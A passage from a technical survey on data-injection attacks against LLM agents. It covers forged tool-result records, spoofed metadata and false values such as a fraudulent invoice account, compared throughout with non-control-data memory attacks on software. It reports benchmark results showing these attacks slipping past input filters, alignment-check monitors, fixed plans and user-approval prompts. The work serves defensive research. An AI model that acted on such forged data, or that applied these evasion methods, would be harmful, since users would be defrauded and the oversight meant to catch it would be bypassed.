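These models all date from around 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The one later result is in Choi's short post *Agent Data Injection*, which reports that the click attack on Anthropic's browser agent still works with Claude Opus 4.8. That is a single demonstration, and no run of the full benchmark on newer models appears to have been published. Promptfoo's *Agent Data Injection via Trusted-Metadata Spoofing*, an entry in a vendor's catalogue of attacks, lists no outside reproduction. It also notes that the researchers' released code leaves out runnable versions of the attacks on real products, to prevent misuse.

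### Two remedies: random identifiers and stripping delimiters

Both remedies target the forged boundary. The first, randomisation, adds a string the attacker cannot predict. In the JSON tests, the software attached six random characters to every field name and told the model to trust only fields that carried them. On web pages, it replaced the element numbers with random ones, as Atlas does. If the six characters are lower-case letters and digits, there are $36^6$, or about 2.2 billion, possible strings, so an attacker who writes a review in advance has practically no chance of guessing the right one.

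The second remedy, sanitisation, deletes delimiter-like characters from untrusted fields before the model reads them. Many characters can pass for a delimiter, so the software has to delete a wide range of them.

| | No defence | Random identifiers | Stripped delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, JSON | 31.3–43.3% | 0–3.0% | 0–3.0% |
| Attack success, web pages | 33.3–100% | 0%, or 60.0–100% if the attacker has the right identifier | 0–26.7% |
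| Correct answers without attack, JSON | 81.2–84.8% | 74.1–83.9% | 67.9–72.3% |
| Correct answers without attack, web pages | 97.8–100% | 97.8–100% | 67.2–80.6% |

Stripping harms performance far more, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters, and ordinary tasks need them. Choi and colleagues call it impractical for that reason. Randomisation lowered most models' scores little or not at all, although Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 81.2% to 74.1% on the JSON questions.

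On web pages, randomisation works only while the identifier stays secret. When the researchers gave the attacker the correct one, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 73.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% with no defence. Perhaps a matching random string makes the forged line look more genuine. On JSON, however, attacks with the correct string still failed at least 97% of the time. The secrecy of the string cannot explain that, so the added instruction about which fields to trust may provide much of the protection. The researchers did not test that instruction alone, which would have separated the two effects.

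Randomisation also needs a field name or identifier to attach the string to. Choi and colleagues say it cannot protect unstructured formats such as Markdown, the lightly formatted text common on GitHub.

### The list entries that still got through

The researchers tested randomisation in a working agent running GPT-5.2. They took 96 user tasks from AgentDojo, switched its tool results to JSON and added 108 forging attacks. With no added defence, the forgeries succeeded 49.1% of the time, while AgentDojo's own instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time. Randomisation cut the forgeries' success rate to 28.7%, from 53 successful attacks to 31, and the agent's task completion rate without attacks fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. Guardrails, a sandbox and fixed plans also let at least a fifth of the forgeries through. Only the strictest form of label tracking stopped them all, but with it the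 agent completed far fewer tasks.

The drop from 49.1% to 28.7% is much smaller than the model-level results would suggest. Most of the attacks that still worked added a fake entry to a list the agent had to process as a whole, such as an extra transaction in an account history the user wanted to total. The random string protects a field when the model looks it up by name. But to total a list, the model goes through everything that resembles a transaction, and it included the fake one even though its field names lacked the right string.

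Unlike the extra receipt in a shared folder, the fake transaction is only text inside a real transaction's description. Ordinary code reading the same JSON would find one transaction with a strange description and leave the fake amount out of the total.

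## Comparison with non-control-data attacks on software

Value substitution resembles what security researchers call a non-control-data attack on ordinary software. An attacker can break into a server by changing one stored value, such as a user number or a yes-or-no flag, while the program runs exactly the steps its developers wrote. Several defences for agents closely resemble those that researchers built for programs, so the earlier work gives some idea of what each one can catch.

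### Memory corruption and control-flow integrity

A running program keeps its data in memory, a long row of numbered cells. Languages such as C and C++ do not check that a write stays inside the space the program set aside for it. Suppose a server reserves 200 cells for a user's name and copies in whatever arrives from the network. If 250 characters arrive, the last 50 overwrite whatever the program stored next to the name. This is a buffer overflow, one of several kinds of memory corruption.

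Some of those neighbouring cells may hold addresses that determine which code the processor runs next. When a program calls a function, it stores a return address, where it will resume when the function ends. A function pointer holds the address of a function that the program will call later. In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (2005), Chen, Xu and colleagues defined control data as data that the processor at some point loads into its program counter, the register holding the address of the next instruction. An attacker who overwrites a return address can send the processor to code of the attacker's choice. Most memory attacks at the time worked this way.

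Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) proposed a general defence in *Control-Flow Integrity*. Before the program runs, a tool analyses its machine code and builds a control-flow graph, a map of the jumps, calls and returns the program may make. Most jumps have a fixed destination, so the tool can check them in advance. The program computes the destinations of the others as it runs. For these, the tool writes a numeric label at each legitimate destination and a check before each jump, and the program stops if the destination has the wrong label. In their example, a sorting function receives a pointer to one of two comparison functions, "less than" or "greater than". Both comparison functions start with the label 17, and the sorting function can call only code that starts with 17.

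This works even if the attacker can rewrite all of the program's data memory. It assumes that nobody can change the code, that the processor won't execute data as code, and that the labels appear nowhere else in the code. On a set of benchmark programs, the checks increased running time by 16% on average and 45% at worst.

Control-flow integrity guarantees only that a program follows a path in its control-flow graph. Abadi and colleagues say that an exploit that stays within this graph will succeed. One of their examples is the Nimda worm, which relied on software misreading an input string, such as a web address, and therefore launching a command shell.

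### Attacks that leave control data alone

Chen and colleagues studied how much an attacker would lose by changing only non-control data. Researchers already knew that such attacks were possible, but generally believed they were rare against real software. Chen and colleagues reviewed the 126 advisories issued from 2000 to 2004 by CERT, a US body that publishes warnings about software flaws, and counted 87 memory corruption flaws, 73 of them in programs that offer a service over a network. They then attacked five network servers through known flaws, changing only non-control data.

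| Server | Value the attack changed | Kind of data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WU-FTPD (file transfer) | The stored number of the logged-in user | User identity | An ordinary user gets an administrator's access to files |
| Null HTTPD (web) | The folder whose programs visitors may run | Configuration | The server runs a command shell for the attacker |
| NetKit Telnetd (remote login) | The name of the program that checks passwords | Configuration | A command shell starts in place of the password check |
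| GHTTPD (web) | The pointer to the requested web address, after the server had checked that address | User input | The server acts on a second address that it never checked |
| An SSH server (secure remote login) | The flag recording whether the user has logged in | Decision-making | The attacker logs in as administrator without the password |

Each attack gave the attacker the same privileges as a control-data attack through the same flaw. In the attack on the file server, the researchers needed to change only one number in memory. After a login, the server runs with that user's rights. Whenever it sets up a file transfer, it briefly takes administrator rights, then reads the user's number from memory to drop back to the user's rights. The researchers logged in as an ordinary user and changed the stored number to 0, which means the administrator. At the next transfer, the server ran its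 usual instructions in their usual order but kept administrator rights. The researchers could then download the system's list of accounts, give their own account administrator status and upload the list again.

Most defences of the time could not detect these attacks. Non-executable memory stops the processor from running code that an attacker has planted in data, but these attacks plant no code. Some intrusion detectors compare the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system with a model of normal behaviour, and Chen and colleagues expected most of their attacks to evade those too. They thought a detector that also learned the usual arguments of each request might detect a web server launching a shell. It would still miss the SSH attack, which alters no argument.

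The non-control-data attacks were harder to build than control-data attacks. They required detailed knowledge of the target program, whereas a corrupted return address works much the same way in any program. The researchers failed to attack the mail server Sendmail because they didn't know it well enough. For the SSH attack, they switched off a checksum test in the server instead of computing the right checksum, although public attack code for computing it already existed. Timing also limited the researchers, because many sensitive values were not in memory when the flaw let them write to it.

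That last difficulty suggested a simple fix. In the SSH server, one extra line resetting the flag after each incoming message would have stopped the attack, because the attacker's change would have been erased before the server used the flag. This fix depends on the program having stored the right value in the first place. No similar fix exists for the forged Acme invoice, because the account number was wrong from the moment the attacker typed it.

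### From one value to a whole computation

Chen and colleagues built their attacks by hand, reading source code. *Automatic Generation of Data-Oriented Exploits* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2015) introduced data-flow stitching, which searches a program for ways to join two of its existing data flows, such as the flow that loads a secret and the flow that sends out replies. The resulting attacks usually changed no more than two or three pointers and did one thing, such as leaking a region of memory.

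*Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) showed that data attacks could do far more. Its introductory example is a file server that handles messages in a loop. A buffer overflow lets each message overwrite the loop's variables, including several pointers and the counter that ends the loop. One ordinary statement in the loop adds a message's size to a running total, and finds both numbers by following pointers. An attacker who redirects the pointers can use this statement to add any number in memory to any other. The attacker can use another statement, which copies a value, to copy any value to any location. By corrupting the counter, the attacker keeps the loop running and makes the server perform a chosen operation on each pass.

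Hu and colleagues call the reused statements gadgets and the loop a dispatcher. With gadgets for arithmetic, copying, reading and writing memory, and jumping within the attacker's own list of operations, the method can carry out any computation a computer can (it is Turing-complete) without the program leaving its control-flow graph.

They searched nine real programs and found 7,518 gadgets and 5,052 dispatchers, and eight of the nine contained gadgets for every operation the method needs. Those counts overstate what an attacker could use, since an attacker can only use gadgets that the flaw can reach. Starting from one known flaw per program, the researchers could reach 1,273 gadgets. They checked samples of these by hand and confirmed that two programs, the file server ProFTPD and the network analyser Wireshark, supported Turing-complete attacks.

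They also built three complete attacks. One stole ProFTPD's private encryption key, which the server kept at an unpredictable address. A chain of eight pointers led to the key, and only the first had a known location. The attack made the server follow this chain in 24 passes, without sending any address over the network.

Later work made such attacks easier to produce. *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks*, a 2019 survey by Cheng, Liljestrand and colleagues, describes BOPC, a compiler that generates them automatically, given a flaw that lets the attacker write anywhere in memory. The survey also lists attacks that switched off a security rule in the Chrome browser and built a false configuration in the web server Nginx over as many as 16 connections. Cheng and colleagues repeated the ProFTPD attack and found that the flawed function ran more than 180 times. Activity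 on that scale leaves traces in a program's control flow, which they argue a monitor could detect. Changing a single flag leaves much less to detect, as does an agent that makes one transfer after one request to pay a bill.

When Chen and colleagues published, attackers had little reason to target non-control data because control-data attacks were easier. The researchers predicted that this would change as defences against control-data attacks spread. By 2016, Hu and colleagues could cite non-control-data attacks on browsers outside the laboratory. Cheng and colleagues in 2019 and Chong (2025), in *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, both concluded that the field had still not dealt with the threat adequately.

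### Data-flow integrity

In 2006, Castro, Costa and Harris, in *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity*, proposed a defence that covers ordinary data as well as control data. It compares the instruction that last wrote a value with the instructions that the source code allows to write it. Their example resembles the SSH server, and in simplified form looks like this:

```
1  logged_in = no
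2  while logged_in is no:
3      receive a message into packet     (flaw: may write too far)
4      if packet has the right password:
5          logged_in = yes
6  process packet
```

The defence first analyses the source code and lists, for each place where the program reads a value, the instructions that could have written it. Line 2 reads `logged_in`, which only lines 1 and 5 write, so its list is {1, 5}. Lines 4 and 6 read `packet`, which only line 3 writes, so their list is {3}.

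The compiler then adds code to the program. Each write now also records its own number in a table with one entry for every four bytes of memory. Each read looks up the entry and compares it with the list. If $W(u)$ is the list for read $u$, and $L(m)$ is the number of the last instruction that wrote to memory location $m$, the program continues only when

$$L(m) \in W(u)$$

If an attacker sends an overlong message in line 3 that overflows into `logged_in` and sets it to yes, the table then holds 3 for that location. When line 2 reads the flag, the program finds that 3 is not in {1, 5} and stops. The attacker cannot change the table to hide this, because the compiler also adds checks that stop any write aimed at it.

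The analysis cannot always determine exactly which instructions might write a value, so it lists any instruction it cannot rule out. The defence may therefore miss an attack, but it stops the program only when the program contains a real error. Castro and colleagues considered this absence of false alarms very important, because users are unlikely to install a defence that breaks working systems. The analysis also treats all the fields of a record as a single unit, so the defence can miss an overflow from one field into another within the same record.

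The defence detected all 18 artificial control-data attacks in a public test set and four attacks on real programs, including the Null HTTPD and SSH attacks that Chen and colleagues designed. It slowed nine processor-heavy benchmark programs by 104% on average, or by 43% in a lighter version that checks only control data and certain local variables. It also used about 50% more memory. On a web server, the full version cut peak throughput by 23% but barely changed response times under light load.

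### Taint tracking

Dynamic taint tracking marks all data that arrives from the network as tainted and copies the mark to any value the program derives from it. It raises an alarm when the program uses a tainted value in a way the rules forbid, for example as the destination of a jump. Unlike data-flow integrity, it can work without the source code.

Taint tracking detects an attack only if the attack uses tainted data in a way the rules forbid. Minos checks only control data, so it would miss the attacks in the table above. TaintCheck can also forbid tainted values in requests to the operating system. Chen and colleagues judged that this would detect some but not all of their attacks. It would also cause false alarms, because some programs legitimately put outside data into such requests. For example, a web server has to use the name a visitor sent to open the page they asked for.

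TaintCheck was also slow. It ran one compression program 37.2 times slower than normal, a slowdown that Castro and colleagues used to argue for their own method.

### Where the two fields match

A program's sequence of instructions corresponds to an agent's plan, and the program's ordinary data corresponds to the arguments of the agent's actions. Choi and colleagues similarly compare an agent's instructions to code and the data it retrieves to non-executable data. Under this comparison, the defences correspond as follows.

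| In a program | In an agent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow: the order of instructions | Plan: the order of tool calls | Many agents choose each step only after reading the last result |
| Ordinary data | Arguments | One argument, such as a shell command, can hold a whole program |
| Control-flow integrity | A plan fixed in advance | A plan covers one request; the graph covers every possible run |
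| Data-flow integrity: which instruction wrote this value? | Provenance checks: which source did this value come from? | Source code determines the permitted writers; the user's request only suggests the permitted sources |
| Taint tracking | Integrity labels | A model can blend all its inputs into one output |
| Address randomisation: storing data at unpredictable addresses | Random identifiers for fields and page elements | A model may use a record without looking up its identifier |

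A fixed plan is in one respect a stronger defence than control-flow integrity, because it can omit actions that the task does not need. The plan for summarising an invoice need not include a transfer, whereas the SSH server's control-flow graph must include the step that opens a shell, because some users are entitled to one. If a plan does include a transfer, however, fixing the plan does not stop an attacker from changing the account number, just as control-flow integrity did not stop an attacker from changing the SSH flag.

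### A false account arrives by the intended route

Memory attacks break a rule that the programmer relied on. The programmer did not intend an incoming message to write to the login flag, and data-flow integrity detects the attack because an instruction wrote somewhere it should not have. The false account number on the Acme invoice breaks no such rule, because the agent took the number from the invoice, as the user intended.

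In Castro and colleagues' example, that number corresponds to the packet, not the flag. Line 6 reads whatever line 3 received, and line 3 is meant to accept messages from unknown senders. If someone with a valid password sends a well-formed but fraudulent order, the data-flow integrity check passes because the right instruction wrote the packet. Data-flow integrity was not designed to judge the contents of a message.

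Removing the invoice from the list of permitted sources would also block legitimate payments, which is the kind of false alarm that Castro and colleagues designed their system to avoid. TaintCheck has the same problem when it forbids outside data in system calls.

A provenance check does work when the value comes from the wrong source. The payment in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* that bypassed the bank's payee record is much closer to the overflow into `logged_in`, because in both cases data ended up in a place that only another source should fill. The analogy therefore holds when an attacker substitutes a value through an unexpected source, but not when the expected source itself contains a false value.

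The remedies differ for the same reason. Every attack that Chen and colleagues built needed a bug that let the attacker corrupt memory, which a memory-safe language would have prevented. They thought the memory-safe languages of 2005 were too slow and too difficult to adopt for many uses, but the solution was clear in principle. The fraudulent invoice, however, needs no bug in the agent, the mail service or the bank.

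### Forged records fall between the two

An email whose body imitates a second email falls somewhere between the corrupted flag and the false account. As in an overflow, text crosses from one field into another, but only in the model's interpretation, so a record of which program wrote each field would show no violation.

Data-flow integrity can rely on its table because the table is stored apart from the data and the attacker cannot write to it. An agent's context has no such separation, so software outside the model has to compare the sender with the mail service's own record.

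Such a comparison is useful only if it treats the email's sender and body separately. An agent that gives the whole email one label cannot tell them apart, just as Castro and colleagues' analysis cannot distinguish fields inside one record. Choi and colleagues similarly say that tracking data through an agent can stop forged records only if the tracking rules are fine-grained enough.

Like address randomisation, random identifiers require the attacker to supply a value that is hard to guess. The strength of both depends partly on the number of possible values. According to research that Chen and colleagues cite, address randomisation on the 32-bit computers of the time gave only 16 to 20 bits of uncertainty, or about 65,000 to one million possibilities, which a determined attacker could try one by one. The six random letters and digits in Choi and colleagues' tests give about 31 bits.

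Some attacks work without the secret, however large it is. The attack on ProFTPD reached the key by following the program's own pointers, so the attacker did not need to know the key's address beforehand. The fake transactions that survived randomisation in Choi and colleagues' agent did not need the right string either.

### A model has no exact data-flow graph

Castro and colleagues could list the instructions permitted to write to `logged_in` because the source code contains every instruction that does so. A language model's code contains no comparable instructions. It runs the same arithmetic whatever the text, and any part of the input can influence any part of the output.

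Data-flow integrity avoids false alarms by listing every writer that might be responsible for a value. If a model has read an invoice, three emails and a web page, the list for a payment's account argument includes all five, so the check can never fail. Taint tracking has the opposite problem. If any of the five sources is untrusted, it treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted and raises an alarm on every payment.

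Designers can recover some precision by moving work out of the model. When software fills in a placeholder, as in the split design described earlier, the data flow in that step is exact and can be checked meaningfully. Only the extraction remains inexact. One reason to limit each extraction to one document and a few named fields is that the list of possible sources for each value is then short enough to be useful.

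### Values that decide what happens next

The login flag in the SSH server is ordinary data under Chen and colleagues' definition, because the processor never loads it as an address. Yet its value determines which branch the server takes, either asking for the password again or opening a shell. Both paths are in the control-flow graph, so control-flow integrity allows either one.

Agents with branching plans have the same problem. The false due date that triggers a late fee selects a branch, and an extra file in a folder of invoices to be paid adds a pass to a loop. Hu and colleagues' dispatchers were also loops that the program was allowed to run, and the attacker controlled how long they ran and what each pass worked on.

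Their attacks also required that each pass through the loop could change what later passes would read. An agent that goes through a shared spreadsheet row by row and writes its results back to the same sheet meets both conditions. The comparison suggests that an attacker might steer such an agent through a series of steps, though the memory-corruption experiments cannot show that this would work. The Acme request has no loop and no branch, so the attacker gets one chance to choose one value.

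Hu and colleagues also point out that some programs contain an interpreter, a component that treats data as commands. A web browser runs scripts, and even C's standard function for printing formatted text can perform arbitrary computation if an attacker controls its formatting argument. An attacker may need to corrupt only a few bytes in such programs. An agent whose plan includes a shell command with text taken from a file is vulnerable in the same way.

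## Why filters, action checks and fixed plans miss it

Most defences against prompt injection are designed to stop an agent from obeying a stranger's commands. Each relies on a sign of this, such as text that reads like an order, a tool call that does not fit the request, or a step that is not in the plan. An agent that pays the Acme invoice into an attacker's account may show none of these signs. Two experiments from 2026 measured how often attacks on data get past such defences.

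### Forged records against a defended agent

Besides randomisation, Choi and colleagues tried several published defences on their GPT-5.2 agent. They tested each one against the 108 forging attacks and AgentDojo's 935 existing instruction injections, under the same conditions. Of the forgeries, 55 were in the office workspace, 28 in travel booking, 16 in Slack and 9 in banking. To judge whether an attack succeeded, the researchers checked the agent's tool calls, the state of the simulated environment, and the text of its arguments and final answers, so a wrong final answer could count as a successful attack even if every tool call was correct.

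| Defence | System tested | What it checks or restricts | Successful forgeries, of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | – | 53 (49.1%) |
| Input filter | Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Whether incoming text looks like an injection | 54 (50.0%) |
| Alignment check | LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | Whether an action fits the user's request | 49 (45.4%) |
| Fixed plan | IsolateGPT | Which steps the agent takes | 44 (40.7%) |
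| Tool permissions | Progent | Which tools and arguments the rules allow | 24 (22.2%) |
| Quarantined reader | CaMeL without its label rules | Which model reads untrusted text | 27 (25.0%) |

The instruction injections succeeded in 0.0% to 0.7% of cases in every setup, or at most 7 of the 935.

With 108 attacks, chance can move a rate near 50% by about nine percentage points either way. The small differences between no defence, the filter and the alignment check could therefore easily be due to chance, and the fixed plan's advantage is doubtful. The drops to 24 and 27 are too large to be due to chance.

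### False values in FactAuthBench

Wang, Ma and colleagues also tested defences on FactAuthBench, their set of 144 paired cases. In each case, the attacker's value comes from a source that should not determine the argument. In one example, the agent takes a location from the text of a review, although the task gives it no reason to rely on reviews for locations.

The table gives the results for both agent models, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-4o.

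| Defence | How it works | Qwen: successful attacks, of 144 | Qwen: benign utility | GPT-4o: successful attacks, of 144 | GPT-4o: benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 134 (93.06%) | 90.28% | 83 (57.64%) | 81.94% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 104 (72.22%) | 91.67% | 75 (52.08%) | 83.33% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text as data | 100 (69.44%) | 92.36% | 86 (59.72%) | 84.72% |
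| MELON | Runs the agent again with the task masked | 114 (79.17%) | 86.81% | 62 (43.06%) | 79.17% |
| AttriGuard | Replays steps to find what caused a tool call | 106 (73.61%) | 86.11% | 67 (46.53%) | 76.39% |
| IPIGuard | Plans the tool calls in advance | 69 (47.92%) | 70.83% | 97 (67.36%) | 81.94% |
| DRIFT | Plans the calls and sets limits on their arguments | 57 (39.58%) | 86.11% | 54 (37.50%) | 79.86% |

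Only CaMeL with its label rules and AuthorityFlow, the researchers' own method, kept attacks below 10% on both models.

### Defences that look for commands

Developers train models to follow the system and user prompts and to treat tool results as data, often by giving each kind of text its own role or delimiter. GPT-5.2 was trained this way, which probably explains why so few instruction injections worked on it even without an added defence. But about half of the forgeries worked on it. Choi and colleagues point out that this training teaches models to separate instructions from data, but not trusted from untrusted fields within the data. It also would not stop a model from copying a false account number from the Acme invoice.

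Sandwiching and spotlighting change the prompt instead of the model. Both reduced successful attacks on Qwen from 134 to about 100, but made little difference with GPT-4o. This is unsurprising, since a model reminded to "pay the Acme invoice" still has to take the number from the invoice. The partial success with Qwen may mean that some attack texts included arguments for their value that a reminder could weaken, but this is a guess because Wang, Ma and colleagues did not break the results down by wording.

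An input filter is a classifier that scores outside text before the agent's model reads it. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small model from Meta, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections (34.9%) and none of the 108 forgeries. Developers train such filters on typical injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and the forged records contained none. The filter also missed 609 instruction injections, but the agent obeyed at most 7, so GPT-5.2 itself provided most of the protection against commands.

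Choi and colleagues suggest training filters to recognise fake tool output and forged metadata. This might catch an email with a second email inside it, because few honest messages look like that. It would not help with the false invoice, because honest invoices contain account numbers too, and a filter that deleted them would leave the agent unable to pay anyone. Ma and colleagues found that two existing filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, already remove harmless content that the agent needs, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

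### Checks on the action

AlignmentCheck uses a second model to read the agent's whole context and judge whether its actions fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 forgeries and referred the other 14 to a human. It correctly identified the injected data as the problem in only one of those 14 cases and gave unrelated reasons in the other 13. Choi and colleagues note that such reasons could lead the human reviewer to the wrong decision.

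The checking model reads the same context as the agent, so a forged sender can fool it too. A false account number is even harder for it to detect, because a transfer to any account fits the request to pay the Acme invoice. Choi and colleagues suggest prompting or training the checking model to verify how the agent has interpreted its data. This could expose a forged record, but the checking model still wouldn't have Acme's real account number.

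Asking the user to approve each action has a similar weakness, because the agent's software writes the approval request. In the click attack, Claude in Chrome told the user it wanted to click on the site but not which element. In the forged-maintainer attack, Claude Code described the malicious package in its approval request as the maintainer's suggestion.

MELON tests whether an action depends on the user's request by running the agent a second time with the request masked and comparing the tool calls from both runs. If an attacker plants a command to transfer money, the transfer should appear in both runs, which shows that the outside text caused it. If the attacker instead plants the false Acme account, the agent has no reason to pay the invoice in the masked run, so the transfer appears only in the normal run and looks like the user's own action.

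In FactAuthBench, MELON let through 114 of the 144 attacks on Qwen. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task correctly in 4 cases, versus 5 with no defence. MELON did somewhat better with GPT-4o, reducing successful attacks from 83 to 62.

A planted command can also evade a masked run. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that tells the agent to forward it to the attacker only if the user asks the agent to pay it. The masked run contains no such request, so the agent does nothing suspicious there.

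AttriGuard replays the agent's steps under changed conditions to see whether outside text caused a tool call. In the Acme payment, the user's request causes the call, so a check on the call should find nothing wrong. A check on the account number would trace it to outside text, but Acme's real number would also come from outside text. AttriGuard let through about half of the attacks on GPT-4o and nearly three quarters on Qwen.

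### Fixed plans and tool permissions

IsolateGPT plans the steps before the agent reads untrusted data, then gives each step to a separate executor that runs the tool and returns the result. Forgeries still succeeded in 44 of 108 cases. Choi and colleagues suspect that the small improvement came from the executors, which each have one narrow task and may give more weight to the expected structure of a result. If so, the plan contributed little, because the forgeries could succeed without changing it.

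A plan could in principle fix every argument as well as every step, but the agent cannot do this for the Acme request without further information, because it has to plan the transfer before it opens the invoice. Choi and colleagues warn that more detailed plans would also make agents less useful, since agents often need to adjust to what they find.

In FactAuthBench, IPIGuard, which also plans tool calls in advance, reduced successful attacks on Qwen from 134 to 69, but successful attacks on GPT-4o rose from 83 to 97. Wang, Ma and colleagues do not explain the increase. Possibly, an agent committed to a particular call fills in the arguments with whatever values it finds in the data, while an agent without a fixed plan might stop or look elsewhere. With Qwen, benign utility also fell by nearly 20 percentage points, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent failed at the task.

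DRIFT's plan also includes limits on arguments, and DRIFT checks for departures from both as the agent works. Of the defences in the FactAuthBench table, it let through the fewest attacks on both models. Such limits can protect a value that the user's request determines, but a request like "pay the Acme invoice" contains no account number to enforce.

Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and which values it may pass to them. It reduced successful attacks from 53 to 24, and the agent still completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without Progent. This is a good result for a defence that does not examine where values come from, but Progent blocked forgeries only when a rule covered the corrupted argument.

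For the Acme request, a rule that permits all transfers would allow the payment to the false account. A rule that permits transfers only to saved payees would block that payment, but also the first one to any new supplier. Someone has to choose between such rules for every tool and keep them up to date. Some systems use a language model to write the rules, but Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate detailed rules automatically and accurately.

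### A quarantined reader without labels

Choi and colleagues also tested CaMeL with its label rules switched off, leaving only the split between a planner model and a quarantined model. The forgery still succeeded in 27 of 108 cases, because it caused the quarantined model to return a wrong value.

Choi and colleagues say the figure fell from 53 because CaMeL stores untrusted data in variables. Presumably this helps because ordinary code can then extract a field, so a model doesn't have to find where it begins and ends. Extracting the right field doesn't help when the attacker has typed a false value in it, as on the Acme invoice.

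### How the two experiments differ

The forgeries and the FactAuthBench attacks exploit different weaknesses, so a defence may stop one and miss the other. A forged record works only if the model misreads the structure of its data, but a FactAuthBench attack can succeed with text that the model reads correctly, as long as the agent relies on it for the wrong purpose.

Choi and colleagues' experiment is the better evidence that resistance to injected commands does not extend to forged data, because it tested both kinds of attack with the same model and defences. Every defence in the table let through forgeries at least 30 times as often as instruction injections. Some of this gap may exist because AgentDojo's injections have been public since 2024, giving developers time to train against them, while the forgeries were new. Newer instruction injections might succeed more often against GPT-5.2,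 but the defences would be no better at stopping forgeries.

FactAuthBench has the advantage of pairing each attack with a clean run of the same task, so task difficulty cannot explain a difference between the runs. Its scoring is also closer to value substitution, because it counts an attack as successful only if the agent executes a call, not if it just gives a misleading answer. However, its models are weaker evidence about current agents than GPT-5.2, and the large gap between them with no defence shows that the success rate depends heavily on the model.

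Only CaMeL appears in both experiments, so the other results can be used to compare types of defence but not individual products. For example, fixed plans let through two fifths of the forgeries and between about half and two thirds of the false values.

Neither experiment fully covers the Acme invoice. A forged sender conflicts with the mail service's record, and the false values in FactAuthBench come from sources that the agent should not have relied on. But the user wants the agent to rely on the invoice, which may be the only thing it reads that gives Acme's account number. In that case, an agent would probably make the false payment at least as often as agents were fooled in the experiments, because it would have no better source to choose.

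### What existing test suites cover

Chang and colleagues examined which kinds of attack appear in nine sets of prompt injection tests, including AgentDojo. They describe each attack by nine properties, each with two categories. One property is whether the attacker wants to change the agent's choice of actions or only the content of its arguments and answers. They call the latter "content-only manipulation". It includes value substitution but also other changes, such as a false figure in a summary.

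They then looked at how often the categories occur together. Nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations, so there are

$$\binom{9}{2} \times 2^2 = 144$$

combinations to cover (the match with FactAuthBench's 144 cases is a coincidence). The nine test sets miss 19 of them, or 13.2%. The gaps are much larger among the less common categories, including content-only manipulation, where 15 of 36 combinations have no test.

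A large test set can still cover few kinds of attack. LLMail-Inject, for example, contains 208,095 attacks from a public competition, but all target one email assistant in four scenarios. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether attacks in two other sets changed actions or content, because the agents in those sets use clicks and keystrokes rather than named tools.

Their own experiment shows how much a gap in coverage can matter. They took 40 user tasks from AgentDojo's workspace setting, each with an existing AgentDojo attack, and had a language model rewrite the attacks. Each rewritten attack changed only content, stayed on the topic of the user's task and took effect only under a stated condition. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent low-cost model.

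| Defence | Successful original attacks, of 40 | Successful rewritten attacks, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 7 (17.5%) |
| MELON | 0 | 8 (20%) |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0 | 3 (7.5%) |
| PromptArmor, a language model that removes injected instructions | 0 | 3 (7.5%) |
| Meta SecAlign-70B, a different model trained to resist injection | 0 | 7 (17.5%) |

Every setup appeared to stop all the original attacks, but CaMeL let through one of the rewritten ones. The rewritten attacks still contain instructions, which may be why the classifier and PromptArmor stopped some of them. With the classifier, however, the agent completed only 40% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 90% with PromptArmor. Since the researchers changed three properties at once, the results do not show how much the switch to content mattered by itself.

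Wang, Li and colleagues had already criticised five older test sets, including AgentDojo, for using tasks that an agent can mostly plan from the user's request alone. A defence that blocks outside information can do well on such tests. Their criticism is a little too broad for AgentDojo, which includes a task where the agent must read a bill to pay it, although its standard attacks do not falsify the bill.

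They tested eight defences on their own benchmark, AgentPI, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Progent and MELON stopped nearly all attacks that tried to make the agent use a different tool. Neither did much better than no defence when the attacker changed an argument, as with the false total for the team dinner. Both also failed to stop false facts that sent the agent down the wrong branch of an if-then request, or planted text that corrupted a calculation.

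Progent also completed fewer than 30% of ordinary tasks in AgentPI, compared with 81.4% in Choi and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models, but the tasks probably explain much of the gap, because strict rules reduce completion more when a task needs values that the agent can learn only by reading. Progent ran faster than the undefended agent because it refused many tasks early. Wang, Li and colleagues counted 34 of 41 published defences that cannot support tasks that depend on such values.

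Tests with a fixed set of attacks can also make a filter look more effective than it is. Ma and colleagues compared AgentDojo's standard attack with attacks that AutoDojo generated for each defended agent. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attacks raised the success rate from 0.0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI. The effect was weaker on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% to 4.6%.

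The filters did worst when the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list. In those tasks, the generated attacks succeeded against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the request specified everything. Ma and colleagues explain that the attacker's text can then pass as ordinary data, so a filter that looks for instructions has little to detect. A false account number can also pass as ordinary data, even when the user has chosen the action.

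Progent and DRIFT held up much better, with attack success at or below 11% in every category of task. This is consistent with their weaker results elsewhere, because most of the attacker's goals in AgentDojo require extra actions, which these defences are good at blocking. A low rate on AgentDojo therefore doesn't show whether an attacker could choose the account for a transfer that the user requested.

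## What integrity labels can detect

Integrity labels record where a value came from, which few of the defences described so far check. Before a tool runs, the software compares each label with a fixed requirement. This comparison does not use a model, so an attacker cannot get past it by wording the invoice more persuasively.

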